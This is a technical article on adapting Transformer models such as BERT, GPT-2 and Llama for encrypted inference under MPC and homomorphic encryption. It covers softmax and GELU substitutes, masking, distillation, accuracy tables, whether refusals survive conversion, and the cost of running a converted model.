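Attention code often has to ignore some positions. These include the meaningless tokens a server adds to shorter texts so that it can process several texts together, and later words when a model generates text. Hugging Face's code hides a position by adding a huge negative number to its score. The exponential of that number is zero, so the position gets no weight.

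Squaring turns the huge negative number into a huge positive one. If a masked position has a score of 0, the code adds −10,000, and the quadratic with c = 5 gives (−9,995)², or about 99.9 million. The masked position would get 99.9998% of the weight when combined with the four scores in the table, whose squares add up to 164. Some versions of the code add minus infinity instead, and the division then has no valid result.

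Li, Shao and colleagues apply the mask after squaring instead of before. They multiply each square by 1 if the position is allowed and by 0 if it is masked, in both the numerator and the denominator. The same change would be harmless in an ordinary Transformer, since multiplying an exponential by zero also removes it. But replacing softmax without moving the mask breaks the model.

Because the weight matrices keep their names and shapes, ordinary BERT software could load the retrained file without an error and then apply softmax and GELU to weights trained for quadratics. The answers would probably be poor, and the provider would get no warning.

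The ReLU substitute works with the existing mask because ReLU turns −10,000 into zero. In *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt*, Liu and Liu (2023) chose it for this reason after ruling out a linear function. If every score in a row is negative, the ReLU outputs sum to zero and the division fails, so they add a small constant to the denominator. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) still uses the ReLU version in its MPC system.

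### What MPCFormer's substitutes save

Li, Shao and colleagues timed each combination on BERT-base. They used 512-token inputs for IMDb, a set of film reviews, and 128-token inputs for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| GELU | Softmax | Speedup on IMDb | Speedup on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Original | 1.24 times | 1.13 times |
| Original | ReLU | 1.76 times | 1.40 times |
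| Quadratic | ReLU | 2.61 times | 1.93 times |
| Original | Quadratic | 2.65 times | 1.55 times |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 5.26 times | 2.20 times |

The original model took 59 seconds at 512 tokens, 40 of them on softmax. The speedups imply that the softmax step takes about 14 seconds with ReLU, which still needs a comparison for every score, and about 3 seconds with the quadratic.

Replacing GELU alone saves little because softmax still takes most of the time. Once softmax is fast, GELU takes about half of the remaining time, so replacing it as well nearly doubles the speed. The two functions took 51 of the run's 59 seconds, so even substitutes that took no time would speed it up by at most a factor of 7.4.

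Replacing softmax speeds up inference more on longer inputs because softmax makes up more of the computation. In BERT-base, softmax computes half as many exponentials as there are GELU evaluations at 128 tokens, the same number at 256, and twice as many at 512. After distillation, the fastest version loses almost no accuracy on IMDb but loses more on GLUE.

Liu and Liu found that traffic was divided differently between GELU and softmax in a two-party system without a dealer. On BERT-Tiny with 128 tokens, GELU required 1,020 MB of communication and softmax 518 MB. For RoBERTa-base, a later variant of BERT-base, replacing GELU with ReLU cut traffic by 63%, and replacing softmax too brought the reduction to 82%. ReLU is a smaller change than MPCFormer's quadratic because it stays close to GELU for most inputs.

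A provider may also have to limit the size of the model's internal values. In preliminary tests, Liu and Liu found that these values grew from block to block until they overflowed the protocol's number format. They added a penalty during training for any value beyond a chosen bound, which they tightened from 32 to 16 as they replaced more functions.

### Dropping the division too

*CipherFormer* (Wang and Kuang, 2024) removes the division from the ReLU substitute for softmax. It computes non-linear functions with garbled circuits, a form of MPC that evaluates an encrypted circuit of logic gates in few rounds. For 100 scores, removing the division cuts the number of resource-intensive gates from 56,300 to 16,200. The attention weights then no longer add up to 1, so the output can grow with the length of the text.

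They go further and apply ReLU to the queries and keys separately, before multiplying them. The servers can then multiply the keys by the values first, which takes L·d² steps instead of L²·d for L tokens and vectors of length d. This changes the function again. For example, the query (1, −1) and the key (1, 1) have a product of 0, but ReLU changes the query to (1, 0), which makes the product 1.

The saving is large only if the text length, L, is much greater than the vector length, d. In three of the four tests, L was 128 and d was 64, so the number of steps fell by half. The models had only one or two layers, which makes the results weak evidence for larger Transformers.

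### Polynomials that work only within a range

Under HE, even a system that keeps GELU has to approximate it with a polynomial, which is accurate only on the interval it was designed for. Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, give the example of a degree-14 polynomial that follows ReLU closely between −1 and 1 but has an error of about 4,090 at 1.5. This error carries into the next layer.

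A wider interval is safer but less accurate at the same degree. Woo and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, the largest error is proportional to the interval's width. Keeping the error small over a wider interval therefore requires a higher degree, which takes more multiplications and often more depth.

MOAI (Zhang and colleagues) approximates GELU with a degree-23 polynomial on the interval from −20 to 10. If a model needs a wider range, MOAI can first apply a cubic that compresses large inputs into that interval, but this uses more multiplicative depth. *SPA* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026) reports that MOAI's GELU uses 8 levels between −5 and 5, and 14 levels between −20 and 20.

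Large language models make the problem worse because a few of their internal numbers are much bigger than the rest. One ciphertext holds many numbers that all go through the same polynomial, so a few outliers raise the degree for all of them. Themis, the Llama 3 system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, reduces outliers by rotating the vectors. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest number. The provider folds the rotations into neighbouring weight matrices in advance, so in exact arithmetic the model's outputs stay the same.

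Themis then runs sample texts through the model, records the smallest and largest inputs to each function, and widens each range by a factor of 1.2. Encyclopedia articles and general web text produced similar ranges, which suggests the samples are a reasonable guide, but a user's text could still produce inputs outside these ranges.

The range limit also causes the masking problem in systems that keep the exponential. At x = −10,000, the formula (1 + x/64)⁶⁴ gives a 141-digit number instead of zero, so an HE system that uses such a formula can't keep the ordinary mask either. It can instead multiply by 0 or 1 after the exponential, as MPCFormer does after squaring. This change to the mask doesn't require retraining.

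### Close approximations that keep the trained weights

Range is less of a problem under MPC because the servers can compare an input with a threshold and choose a formula accordingly. *EncFormer* (2026) uses a GELU from an earlier system, Bolt, that returns the input above 2.7, zero below −2.7, and a degree-four polynomial in between. True GELU at −2.7 is about −0.009, so returning zero there changes very little. PUMA uses a similar piecewise GELU. These approximations need comparisons, which MPCFormer's quadratic avoids, but they work with the original weights.

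Comparisons are slow in HE, so recent work looks for better polynomials. Li, Wu and Miao use the fact that GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. When x is 2, this gives 1.954 − (−0.046) = 2. GELU(x) is therefore x/2 plus a remainder that is the same for x and −x, so a polynomial in x² can approximate the remainder. Between −5 and 5, their GELU takes 7 multiplications of encrypted numbers and 1.59 seconds per batch, compared with 23 multiplications and 5.16 seconds for MOAI's. The same method works for SiLU, the activation function in Meta's Llama models.

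They also put the polynomials into two published models without changing any weights, and ran the models in plaintext on four multiple-choice tests. Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.4%, compared with 63.3% for the original. Google's Gemma-4-E2B scored 55.4%, compared with 55.5% with exact GELU. The ranges came from training examples for each test, so the scores don't measure how well one fixed set of polynomials would handle arbitrary prompts.

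A poorly fitted approximation can damage the same model. With the GELU approximation from NEXUS, Gemma's score fell to 52.5%, and the model gave no valid answer to 1,609 of 29,536 questions. Inputs outside the intended range are a likely cause. The approximation's largest error was 0.0007 for inputs between −5 and 5, but 6.5 in a stress test between −20 and 20.

Another option is to use a lookup table for part of softmax. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of HE for text generation. The first handles many numbers at once and computes the exponentials with a polynomial. The second handles single numbers and can apply a lookup table while it bootstraps, which suits the one reciprocal that each row of softmax needs. Softmax over 1,024 scores takes 22.2 seconds with both kinds, compared with 44.1 seconds with the first alone.

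A single table of 2,048 entries is too coarse to approximate a reciprocal over a wide range of inputs. Yu and colleagues divide the range into segments and put more entries where the function changes quickly. Their method raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.4% on average, compared with 116% for an earlier system that used single tables.

### Encrypted softmax substitutes that still need training

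Powerformer replaces softmax with (x + c)ᵖ divided by a fixed number, where p is odd. This removes the exponential, the maximum and the division by a hidden number, and can take as few as two levels of multiplicative depth. *CGF-Softmax* tested this replacement on Llama-3.2-1B with Clinc150, a benchmark for sorting requests into 150 categories. Even after retraining, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 81.4%.

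The paper's own method keeps the exponential but estimates the denominator. The sum of n exponentials is n times their average, and if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², that average is close to exp(μ + σ²/2). The weight of token i becomes

exp(xᵢ − μ − σ²/2 − ln n),

which has no division and needs no maximum. On the four scores used earlier, μ is 1 and σ² is 5, and the weights are 41.2%, 5.6%, 0.8% and 0.1%. They have the same ratios as in softmax, but they add up to only 48%.

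This replacement took 3.3 seconds on a 256 × 256 table of scores, while a close approximation of softmax took 107.7 seconds. The replacement was faster mainly because it avoided bootstrapping. After retraining, accuracy on Clinc150 was 87.0%, slightly higher than the original model's. An ordinary mask would distort the mean and variance, so the servers would have to exclude masked positions when computing them.

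CGF-Softmax has a formula similar to softmax, but its output is not close enough to use with the original model weights. In an image model, the two largest terms its estimate omits had a combined standard deviation of 6.81 before fine-tuning and 3.85 afterwards. Unless smaller terms cancel it, an error of 3.85 in the exponent changes every attention weight in a row by a factor of 47. The model evidently learns to tolerate such errors during fine-tuning.

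## How much training does a changed model need?

A Transformer with close approximations, such as PUMA's, can keep its published weights without further training. Bigger changes require retraining, and some designs need a new model trained from scratch. Reported conversion times range from half an hour to a few hours on one graphics processor. The converted models are small, though, and most perform a single task, so these times are a poor guide to how long it would take to convert a large general-purpose model.

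### Why copied weights fail

Training fits each layer of a Transformer to the outputs of the layers before it. If GELU is replaced throughout the model, the first layer passes slightly wrong numbers to the second, which adds its own error and passes both on. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the error it receives by 20%. The total error is 0.40 after 12 layers and 3.9 after 24, so doubling the depth makes it about ten times as large.

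A changed model can be useless without retraining, as were the BERT given BatchNorm and the GPT-2 that sent its hidden states again. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a task's labelled examples, does not always fix this. It measures error only in the final answer, and the resulting correction has to pass back through every changed layer to reach the first. A quadratic's slope grows with its input, so the correction can become very large on the way.

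Li, Shao and colleagues found that starting from copied weights can be worse than starting from random ones in a deep model. They replaced the slow functions in BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and fine-tuned it without distillation. On IMDb's film reviews, it scored 50.0% with copied weights, the same as guessing, and 87.1% with a random start. On language-understanding tests, it averaged 43.5 with copied weights and 59.3 with a random start. Copied weights still helped in BERT-base, which has half as many layers, averaging 68.5 on the same tests compared with 60.1 for a random start.

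### Matching the original layer by layer

Knowledge distillation trains a changed model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs and inner representations of the original, called the teacher. In MPCFormer, both models process the same text, and training reduces the mean squared difference between them at four points:

- the output of the embedding layer
- the attention weights in every layer
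- the hidden states after every layer
- the final prediction

The student trains on the first three points together, then on the prediction. Because every layer has its own target, a correction no longer has to pass through the whole network. The teacher also provides much more information than the labels. For a 128-token text, BERT-base produces about 2.4 million attention weights and 1.2 million hidden-state numbers for the student to match, while the text has one label.

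Li, Shao and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on IMDb and on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Every version below starts from copied weights. The original BERT-base scores 94.1 on IMDb and averages 73.1 on the three GLUE tasks.

| GELU | Softmax | IMDb, fine-tuned | IMDb, distilled | GLUE, fine-tuned | GLUE, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
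| Original | ReLU | 93.8 | 94.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Original | Quadratic | 90.6 | 94.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Quadratic | Original | 87.5 | 94.0 | 43.0 | 72.6 |
| Quadratic | ReLU | 86.8 | 94.0 | 48.2 | 69.8 |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 87.3 | 93.9 | 40.8 | 68.4 |

When quadratics replace both GELU and softmax, the average GLUE score is 40.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.4 after distillation. Most of the drop in the score comes from the quadratic GELU. Replacing only GELU lowers the fine-tuned average to 43.0, while replacing only softmax with a quadratic lowers it to 69.7. A provider who keeps GELU and uses the ReLU softmax gains almost nothing from distillation, but that version is only 1.4 times as fast as the original on GLUE.

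For each GLUE task, Li, Shao and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned versions and deliberately did little tuning of the distilled ones, so the distilled versions did not have the advantage of better tuning.

### Losses on individual tasks

The average score across eight GLUE tasks falls from 82.8 for the original BERT-base to 80.3 for the distilled version with both quadratics. The drop varies widely between tasks. The table shows seven of them, ordered by number of training examples.

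| Task | Examples | Original | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | 84.7 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 108,000 | 91.7 | 69.8 | 90.6 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 93.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 57.8 | 0 | 52.6 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | 89.1 | 36.1 | 80.3 |
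| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 88.7 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 2,500 | 69.7 | 52.7 | 64.9 |

The distilled model loses at most 1.1 points on the three largest tasks, but 8.8 on STS-B and about 5 on CoLA and RTE. The smaller tasks have less text for training the student to imitate the teacher, which probably explains much of the difference.

The fine-tuned model's scores on MRPC and RTE are no evidence that it learned anything. On MRPC, a model that answers "yes" to every pair gets an F1 score of about 81, because about two thirds of the pairs do mean the same thing. On RTE, always giving the more common answer scores 52.7%.

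The larger models that Li, Shao and colleagues distilled also scored close to their originals. After conversion, BERT-large ran 5.9 times as fast, and its IMDb score fell from 95.0% to 94.5%. A milder pair of substitutes made it twice as fast and lowered its average on MNLI, QNLI and RTE from 85.3 to 84.6. With both quadratic substitutes, RoBERTa-base's average on the same tasks fell from 85.8 to 84.5.

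### How much data distillation needs

MPCFormer's main distillation stage takes 5 to 50 epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the task. Training the prediction layer takes another 5 epochs. Tasks with small datasets need more epochs but less training overall. Fifty epochs of RTE cover about 125,000 examples, while 5 epochs of MNLI cover nearly 2 million.

The student may not need the whole dataset. Li, Shao and colleagues report that about 2% of the examples for QNLI (roughly 2,200) and SST-2, and about 5% for MRPC (roughly 175) and RTE, were enough to train a good student. They measured each result as a percentage of the score from training on all the data. The MRPC result is hard to interpret because answering "yes" every time would already reach 92% of that score. The QNLI and SST-2 results are more convincing because guessing would score much lower.

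The saving applies only to the conversion. The provider first needs a teacher that performs the task well, and training that teacher may take the full dataset.

Distillation can also work from random weights. Li, Shao and colleagues distilled a student this way for ten times as many epochs as one that started from the old weights. It matched that student on QNLI, at 90.6%, and came within two points on SST-2, but reached only 60.0 on STS-B, compared with 80.8. Copying the old weights therefore shortens training on large tasks and improves accuracy on small ones.

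### Closer substitutes need less training

*CGF-Softmax* compares two softmax replacements under the same training procedure on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. The model with Powerformer's power function needed 20 epochs to reach its best accuracy and still lost several points on the 150-category test. The model with the paper's own replacement, which keeps the exponential, needed 5 epochs and stayed within 1% of the original on all three tests.

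For image models, retraining only the attention layers was enough, which further reduced the computation needed. The paper also describes how a provider who already plans to fine-tune a model for a task can avoid a separate conversion stage by replacing softmax first. This does not help with a model that has already been fine-tuned for its task.

### Conversions that did not converge

The same recipes can fail on a text generator. Liang and colleagues tried to train GPT-2 with THE-X's changes and with MPCFormer's quadratic softmax, and neither version converged on any of their three datasets. The quadratic version failed even with layer-by-layer distillation. A version with MPCFormer's ReLU softmax did converge.

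According to Liang and colleagues, THE-X failed to converge because it simplifies every LayerNorm. MERGE, which simplifies only one of the two LayerNorms in each layer, converged.

The quadratic softmax's failure is more surprising, because in BERT-base it was much easier to train than the quadratic GELU. One possible cause is the attention mask, which a text generator needs in every training example to hide later words. If the code still applied the mask before squaring, those words would have received nearly all the weight, and the quadratic version could not have learned properly. The ReLU version works with the ordinary mask.

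The training settings may also have contributed to the failures. Liang and colleagues ran the competing methods with the settings in those methods' own code, which their designers had chosen for BERT, while MERGE had settings chosen for GPT-2. The failures suggest that a training recipe for BERT may not transfer directly to GPT-2, but the competing methods might have worked with other settings.

### A training bill for small models

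Liang and colleagues report that MERGE takes 0.09 hours per 1,000 training steps on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. A run of 30,000 steps takes 2.7 hours on one GPU, so a provider with twenty task-specific models of this size would need 54 GPU-hours to convert them all. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the number of steps as 50,000, which would raise the total to 90 GPU-hours if each step took the same time.

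This is a small amount of compute, although the estimate assumes that every run succeeds the first time. If each model needed five trial runs to find good settings, the shorter runs would take 270 GPU-hours in total. Each time an original model was updated, it would have to be converted again.

A model with 8 billion weights is about 65 times as large as GPT-2, so training it for 30,000 steps with the same batches would take roughly 175 GPU-hours on similar hardware, if the model fitted in memory. Model size alone would therefore not make the training impractical. But those steps cover at most 61 million tokens, which may be enough text for one kind of dialogue. A general-purpose model also has to write code, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, and a student that imitates its teacher on booking conversations may still differ from it on other tasks.

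A provider converting a model may also lack suitable training data. MPCFormer is designed for a provider that got its pre-trained weights from elsewhere and has data only for its own task. This works for a film-review classifier, which has to match the original model only on film reviews. To convert a general model, the provider would need text that covers all the original model's abilities, and developers who publish weights often keep the training data private.

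Many general models are also later trained on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. Someone converting such a model without those examples can use the teacher model to generate answers for distillation. This adds computing time and requires someone to choose prompts that cover the behaviour worth keeping, none of which is included in the 54 GPU-hours.

### Models trained for encryption from the start

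Another option is to design the model for encryption before any training. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, did this for HE with a two-layer model in the style of BERT. They replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which gives a query vector q and a key vector k the weight

exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√n)),

where ‖q − k‖ is the distance between the vectors and n is their length. The exponent is never positive, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1. The server therefore doesn't need to find the maximum, and the design also omits the division that makes softmax weights add up to 1.

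The Gaussian kernel uses the distance between the query and key, while softmax uses their dot product. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with a query of 2 and keys of 2 and 4. The products are 4 and 8, so softmax gives the second key 98% of the weight. The Gaussian kernel gives the first key a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.14. A matrix trained to produce keys for softmax can therefore direct attention to the wrong token under the kernel.

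Rho and colleagues largely follow the set-up of *Cramming*, a 2023 paper by Geiping and Goldstein about training a language model on one graphics processor in a day. They do not give a training time for their own model. In the last 100 steps of pre-training, they add a penalty whenever the input to a function falls outside the range where the function's polynomial approximation is accurate.

The next table gives scores out of 100. The first column of scores is for the ordinary 12-layer BERT-base that Li, Shao and colleagues used. The last column is for a two-layer model trained for its task under encryption by updating only small add-ons to the attention matrices.

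| Task | BERT-base | Two layers, softmax | Two layers, Gaussian | Gaussian, encrypted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 57.8 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 15.8 |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 81.5 |
| RTE | 69.7 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| STS-B | 89.1 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 81.9 |
| QNLI | 91.7 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 78.3 |

With two layers, the Gaussian kernel and softmax perform about equally well, averaging 71.0 and 70.7 over the six scores. Both models are well below BERT-base, which averages 82.0. The provider therefore loses much more accuracy by using a small model than by changing its attention. The small model is also a weak test of the change, because its MRPC scores are only slightly above the 81 that always answering "yes" would get, so even a harmful change could not lower them much.

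Replacing softmax cut encrypted inference from 42.4 to 26.5 seconds on one GPU, with the same small add-ons in both models. The provider has to train a new language model to get this 1.6x speedup.

Training is much slower if the examples must stay secret. A provider can convert a model in plaintext on its own data, but a hospital that wants to train one on patient notes may have to send them encrypted. In tests by Rho and colleagues, one encrypted training pass through QNLI took 202 hours on eight graphics processors, or about 1,600 GPU-hours. It would have taken 822 hours without the Gaussian kernel and the small add-ons.

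Other designs that depart this far from the standard Transformer, including Jha and Reagen's model without LayerNorm, also require extensive training. Power-Softmax, a 2024 design for large language models, replaces each exponential with an even power of the score and keeps the division. *CGF-Softmax* points out that Power-Softmax can reverse the order of negative scores, as can MPCFormer's quadratic.

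### Adapting a checkpoint to a new kind of attention

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Rho and colleagues' system, avoids training a new language model. It starts from a two-layer BERT that Google published and replaces its softmax with a kernel. It retrains only the query, key and value matrices and the kernel's settings, about 3.5 million weights in total. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and LayerNorms stay unchanged.

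Training teaches the model both to fill in missing words in ordinary text and to match the original BERT's hidden states and predictions. Zhang and colleagues report 500,000 steps in 30 to 60 minutes. That is at least 139 steps per second, so each step must process very little text.

They tested the Gaussian kernel and an alternative called the Epanechnikov kernel, whose weight is

ReLU(1 − ‖q − k‖² / (2η²)).

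The number η sets how far attention reaches. It starts at 8 in this model, so any key more than about 11.3 away from the query gets a weight of exactly zero. This kernel has no exponential, and FELID computes the ReLU as part of bootstrapping.

The next table gives the scores after ordinary plaintext fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Task | Softmax | Gaussian, trained from scratch | Gaussian, adapted | Epanechnikov, adapted |
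|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 83.3 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| RTE | 58.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.7 |
| STS-B | 84.2 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 82.3 |

The adapted models do about as well as the one trained from scratch, so an hour of adaptation may be enough at this size. On STS-B, the most informative of the three tasks, every replacement scores 1 to 2 points below softmax. The apparent gains on RTE are not reliable, because its evaluation set has only 277 pairs and the difference between 58.8 and 61.0 is six answers.

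Zhang and colleagues tested only two layers, arguing that a two-layer model contains every kind of interaction found in a deeper one and that running time grows in proportion to the number of layers. This argument is reasonable for speed but weaker for accuracy, because errors can build up with depth, as they did in BERT-large.

They also call FELID "fully compatible with existing model designs", but the existing design they mean is Rho and colleagues' modified one. FELID fails the checkpoint test used here, although most of its weights are still Google's.

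### Do robustness and safety training survive?

Two models with the same test score can behave differently on unusual or hostile inputs. Li, Shao and colleagues worried that their substitutes might make BERT more sensitive to small changes in its input. They tested this with attacks that alter words in a text until a classifier gives the wrong answer.

The distilled model with both quadratics was moderately easier to fool with the three attacks that use only the model's output scores. One of them, BERT-Attack, succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose its changes, succeeded 51% of the time, down from 55%. The distilled model may not be more robust to such attacks, since its quadratics may simply make the gradients a worse guide to which words to change. Li, Shao and colleagues conclude that the effect on robustness is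 moderate, which is fair for one small classifier.

The test doesn't address safety training, because a BERT classifier has none. A chat model may have learned to refuse requests for help with a crime, and converting it could weaken that behaviour without lowering its scores on ordinary tasks. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on the texts in the training set. If those texts contain no harmful requests, the training doesn't directly check whether the student still refuses them. Some refusals might survive anyway, because the student starts with the teacher's weights and is trained to match its internal representations.

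Refusals matter more in secure inference than in plaintext deployment because the provider can't read the prompt or the answer and so can't run an ordinary filter on them. Any filter has to run inside the secure computation and slows it down further.

Before offering the converted model, a provider can check whether it refuses harmful requests as often as the original. Both versions run in plaintext during development, so engineers can give them the same requests and compare the results. They can also add harmful requests to the distillation set, together with the original model's refusals. This requires access to the original model but not to its safety training data.

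## What does a separate encrypted version cost a model provider to run?

A provider that changes a model for encrypted inference has to retrain it, write and test code for it, and keep it up to date alongside the original. These costs are separate from the cost of the cryptography, which the provider would pay even if the model were unchanged.

### What the cryptography costs on its own

The company Belfort opened Bel-0, an encrypted language model, to the public on November 30, 2026. It shows the computing resources that encryption requires when the model itself is unchanged. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, describes it as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B running under HE on eight Nvidia B200 chips. It uses the original weights, according to Faisal's *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (2026).

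Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second, for one user at a time. For comparison, imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) reports about 170 tokens per second for GLM-5.2, an open model, when 16 users share a machine with the same eight chips. The plaintext machine produces about 100 times as much text, and the gap would probably be wider if both ran the same model, because GLM-5.2 is much larger.

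HE also needs evaluation keys, which let the server compute on a user's ciphertexts without decrypting them. In Bel-0, one set takes up about 45 GB, so storing separate sets for 10,000 users would take about 450 TB. Each user would have to upload their set once, which would take about five hours at 20 megabits per second.

MPC has different overheads. Dong and colleagues recommend that three cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each host one of PUMA's servers. The provider needs three contracts and has to pay for traffic between the servers. Each server holds two 64-bit parts of every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 GB on each server, compared with 14 GB in plaintext at 16 bits per weight. The standard libraries for packing data could handle only 2 GB at a time, so Dong and colleagues had to add code to split larger models into chunks.

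A changed architecture can reduce computing time and traffic, but it does not remove the need for separate keys or independent servers.

### Porting a model by hand

Dong and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of manual work. MPCFormer and MERGE require engineers to modify the architecture. Other systems, including Iron and Bolt, require them to reimplement the model in the system's own code, often in C++.

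If the architecture changes, engineers have to write the replacement layers and the code that trains them. A provider may also have to rewrite the model in C++, but this isn't a cost of changing the architecture, because it may be necessary even if the model computes the same function as before.

The open-source project *fhe-llm-demo* gives an independent view of what a port involves. Its model is tiny, with vectors of 16 numbers, one feed-forward block and a vocabulary of 65 tokens. It answers 20 memorised questions. Even so, the developer had to write:

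- a training program, with a polynomial that replaces GELU
- a check that numbers stay within the polynomial's range
- a client program that packs data into 27 vectors for encryption
- C++ code for the encrypted computation
- a plaintext twin of the model for testing

Most of the project is in Rust, but the encrypted part has to be in C++ because the cloud platform it runs on offers its recording interface only in that language. The project's notes do not include the number of hours the work took, and much of the code might be reusable for a larger model. The project is still a useful example because its developer had no rival system to criticise.

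Engineers who port a model from a research paper also have to catch the paper's mistakes. To run LLaMA-7B in PUMA, Dong and colleagues approximate its activation function, SiLU, with polynomials. For an input of 2, the polynomial printed in the 2025 paper gives 9.44, but SiLU gives 1.76. Reversing the order of the coefficients gives 1.76, so the printed order is almost certainly a misprint, and copying it would break the model.

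Compilers could remove much of this work. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that runs on encrypted data. It can compile pre-trained models, although Kun's four examples are small. A compiler helps whether or not the model's architecture has changed, but it can't choose a substitute for softmax and retrain the weights.

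Code written for one encrypted system may also be hard to reuse in another. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 HE frameworks that have run language models of up to 8 billion weights. The frameworks differ in how they pack data into ciphertexts, how closely they follow the original model, and which software and hardware they use.

### Software on the user's device

Every secure system needs a program on the user's device to turn text into tokens, protect the input and read the answer. If a new model splits text into tokens differently, users need to update this program even if the rest of the system is compatible.

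Building one-hot vectors on the device adds little to this cost. The program needs the vocabulary size, but the update that delivers the new tokens can include the new size.

The cost is higher if the device stores the embedding table. For GPT-2 small, the table takes up about 154 MB at 32 bits per number, and the provider has to distribute a new copy whenever retraining changes it. A device with an old table would send vectors with the right length but the wrong values. The servers receive only encrypted numbers, so they would not detect the error. The provider must either reject old client programs or keep the old model running until everyone has updated.

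In plaintext deployment, the provider can replace the model on its own machines without changing anything on the user's side.

### Serving and testing two models

Storing a second set of weights costs very little. A copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which would cost 32 cents a month if storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping the two versions in sync takes more effort. Engineers have to record which converted model came from which original, and a provider with separate models for twenty customers would have to maintain twenty pairs.

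The new architecture is only part of the reason an encrypted service loses fast attention software. Plaintext services use programs such as FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks so that the chip never has to store the whole table of scores. These programs need plaintext numbers, so secure systems can't use them even if the model stays the same.

The loss does matter if the provider also wants to serve the changed model in plaintext, so that both services give the same answers. FlashAttention is built around softmax and would need a new version for MPCFormer's quadratic. That version might be simpler, since a quadratic doesn't require finding the largest score, but someone would have to write and maintain it for each type of chip. Plaintext customers would also have to accept any loss of accuracy, although they gain nothing from the change. If the provider keeps the original model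 for them instead, the two services will sometimes disagree.

Testing is much easier with an unchanged model. Engineers can run the same prompt in plaintext and under encryption, and any large difference suggests a fault in the secure version. In one example from Dong et al., PUMA and plaintext LLaMA-7B produced the same text for more than 20 tokens.

If the encrypted version of a changed model gives a different answer from the original model, the cause could be a bug in the encrypted code or the retraining. To identify the cause, engineers need a plaintext copy of the changed model, like the one in *fhe-llm-demo*. They can find bugs by comparing this copy with the encrypted version, and measure the effect of retraining by comparing it with the original. The second comparison is harder to automate because two different answers may both be acceptable.

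Customer complaints are also harder to investigate. Under any secure system, the provider can't look up the prompt that led to a bad response and has to ask the user for it. If the model was changed for secure inference, engineers also have to check whether the changes caused the problem.

### When does conversion pay for itself?

Conversion saves money if

N × s > F,

where N is the number of queries the provider serves before replacing the model, s is the saving per query, and F is the fixed cost of converting, testing and maintaining the second version.

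For example, MERGE saves about 201 GB of traffic per query for GPT-2 at a sequence length of 128, counting both directions. Cloud companies usually charge for data leaving their network but not for data entering it. If half of the saved traffic is outbound, the provider saves the price of sending about 100 GB per query.

Liang and colleagues retrained the model on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Their shorter run would take 2.7 hours and cost $8.10 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. The next table shows how many queries would repay this amount at three assumed transfer prices. The last column adds an assumed $10,000 for engineering.

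| Transfer price per GB | Saving per query | Queries to repay training | Queries to repay training and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $1.00 | 9 | about 10,000 |
| $0.05 | $5.02 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| $0.09 | $9.04 | 1 | about 1,100 |

If data transfer costs five cents per gigabyte, the savings from two queries cover the cost of training. Covering the engineering cost takes about 2,000 queries, which one pair of machines could serve in four days of continuous use. The provider would also save about 19 minutes of its own GPU time per query, worth about another dollar at $3 per hour.

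The saving depends on what the provider would otherwise run. About 70 GB of the reduction comes from embedding lookup, and the provider might avoid most of that by reusing one masked copy of the embedding table. Without those 70 GB, the saving at five cents per gigabyte falls to about $3.30 per query, and conversion would pay for itself after about 3,000 queries, which is more than before but still quick.

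The fixed cost is much less certain, because no provider appears to have published what it spends on porting, testing or maintaining a converted Transformer. A team that needed six months instead of a few weeks could easily spend many times the assumed $10,000.

Even if conversion saves money, customers may not want the result, and a provider can't recover even a small fixed cost if nobody uses the service. Full MERGE still takes 171 seconds, assuming a 10-gigabit link, and the remaining 122 GB of traffic would cost the provider about $3 per query at five cents per gigabyte. On a 100-megabit connection, sending one side's share of the traffic would take about 81 minutes. The text is also worse than the original model's.

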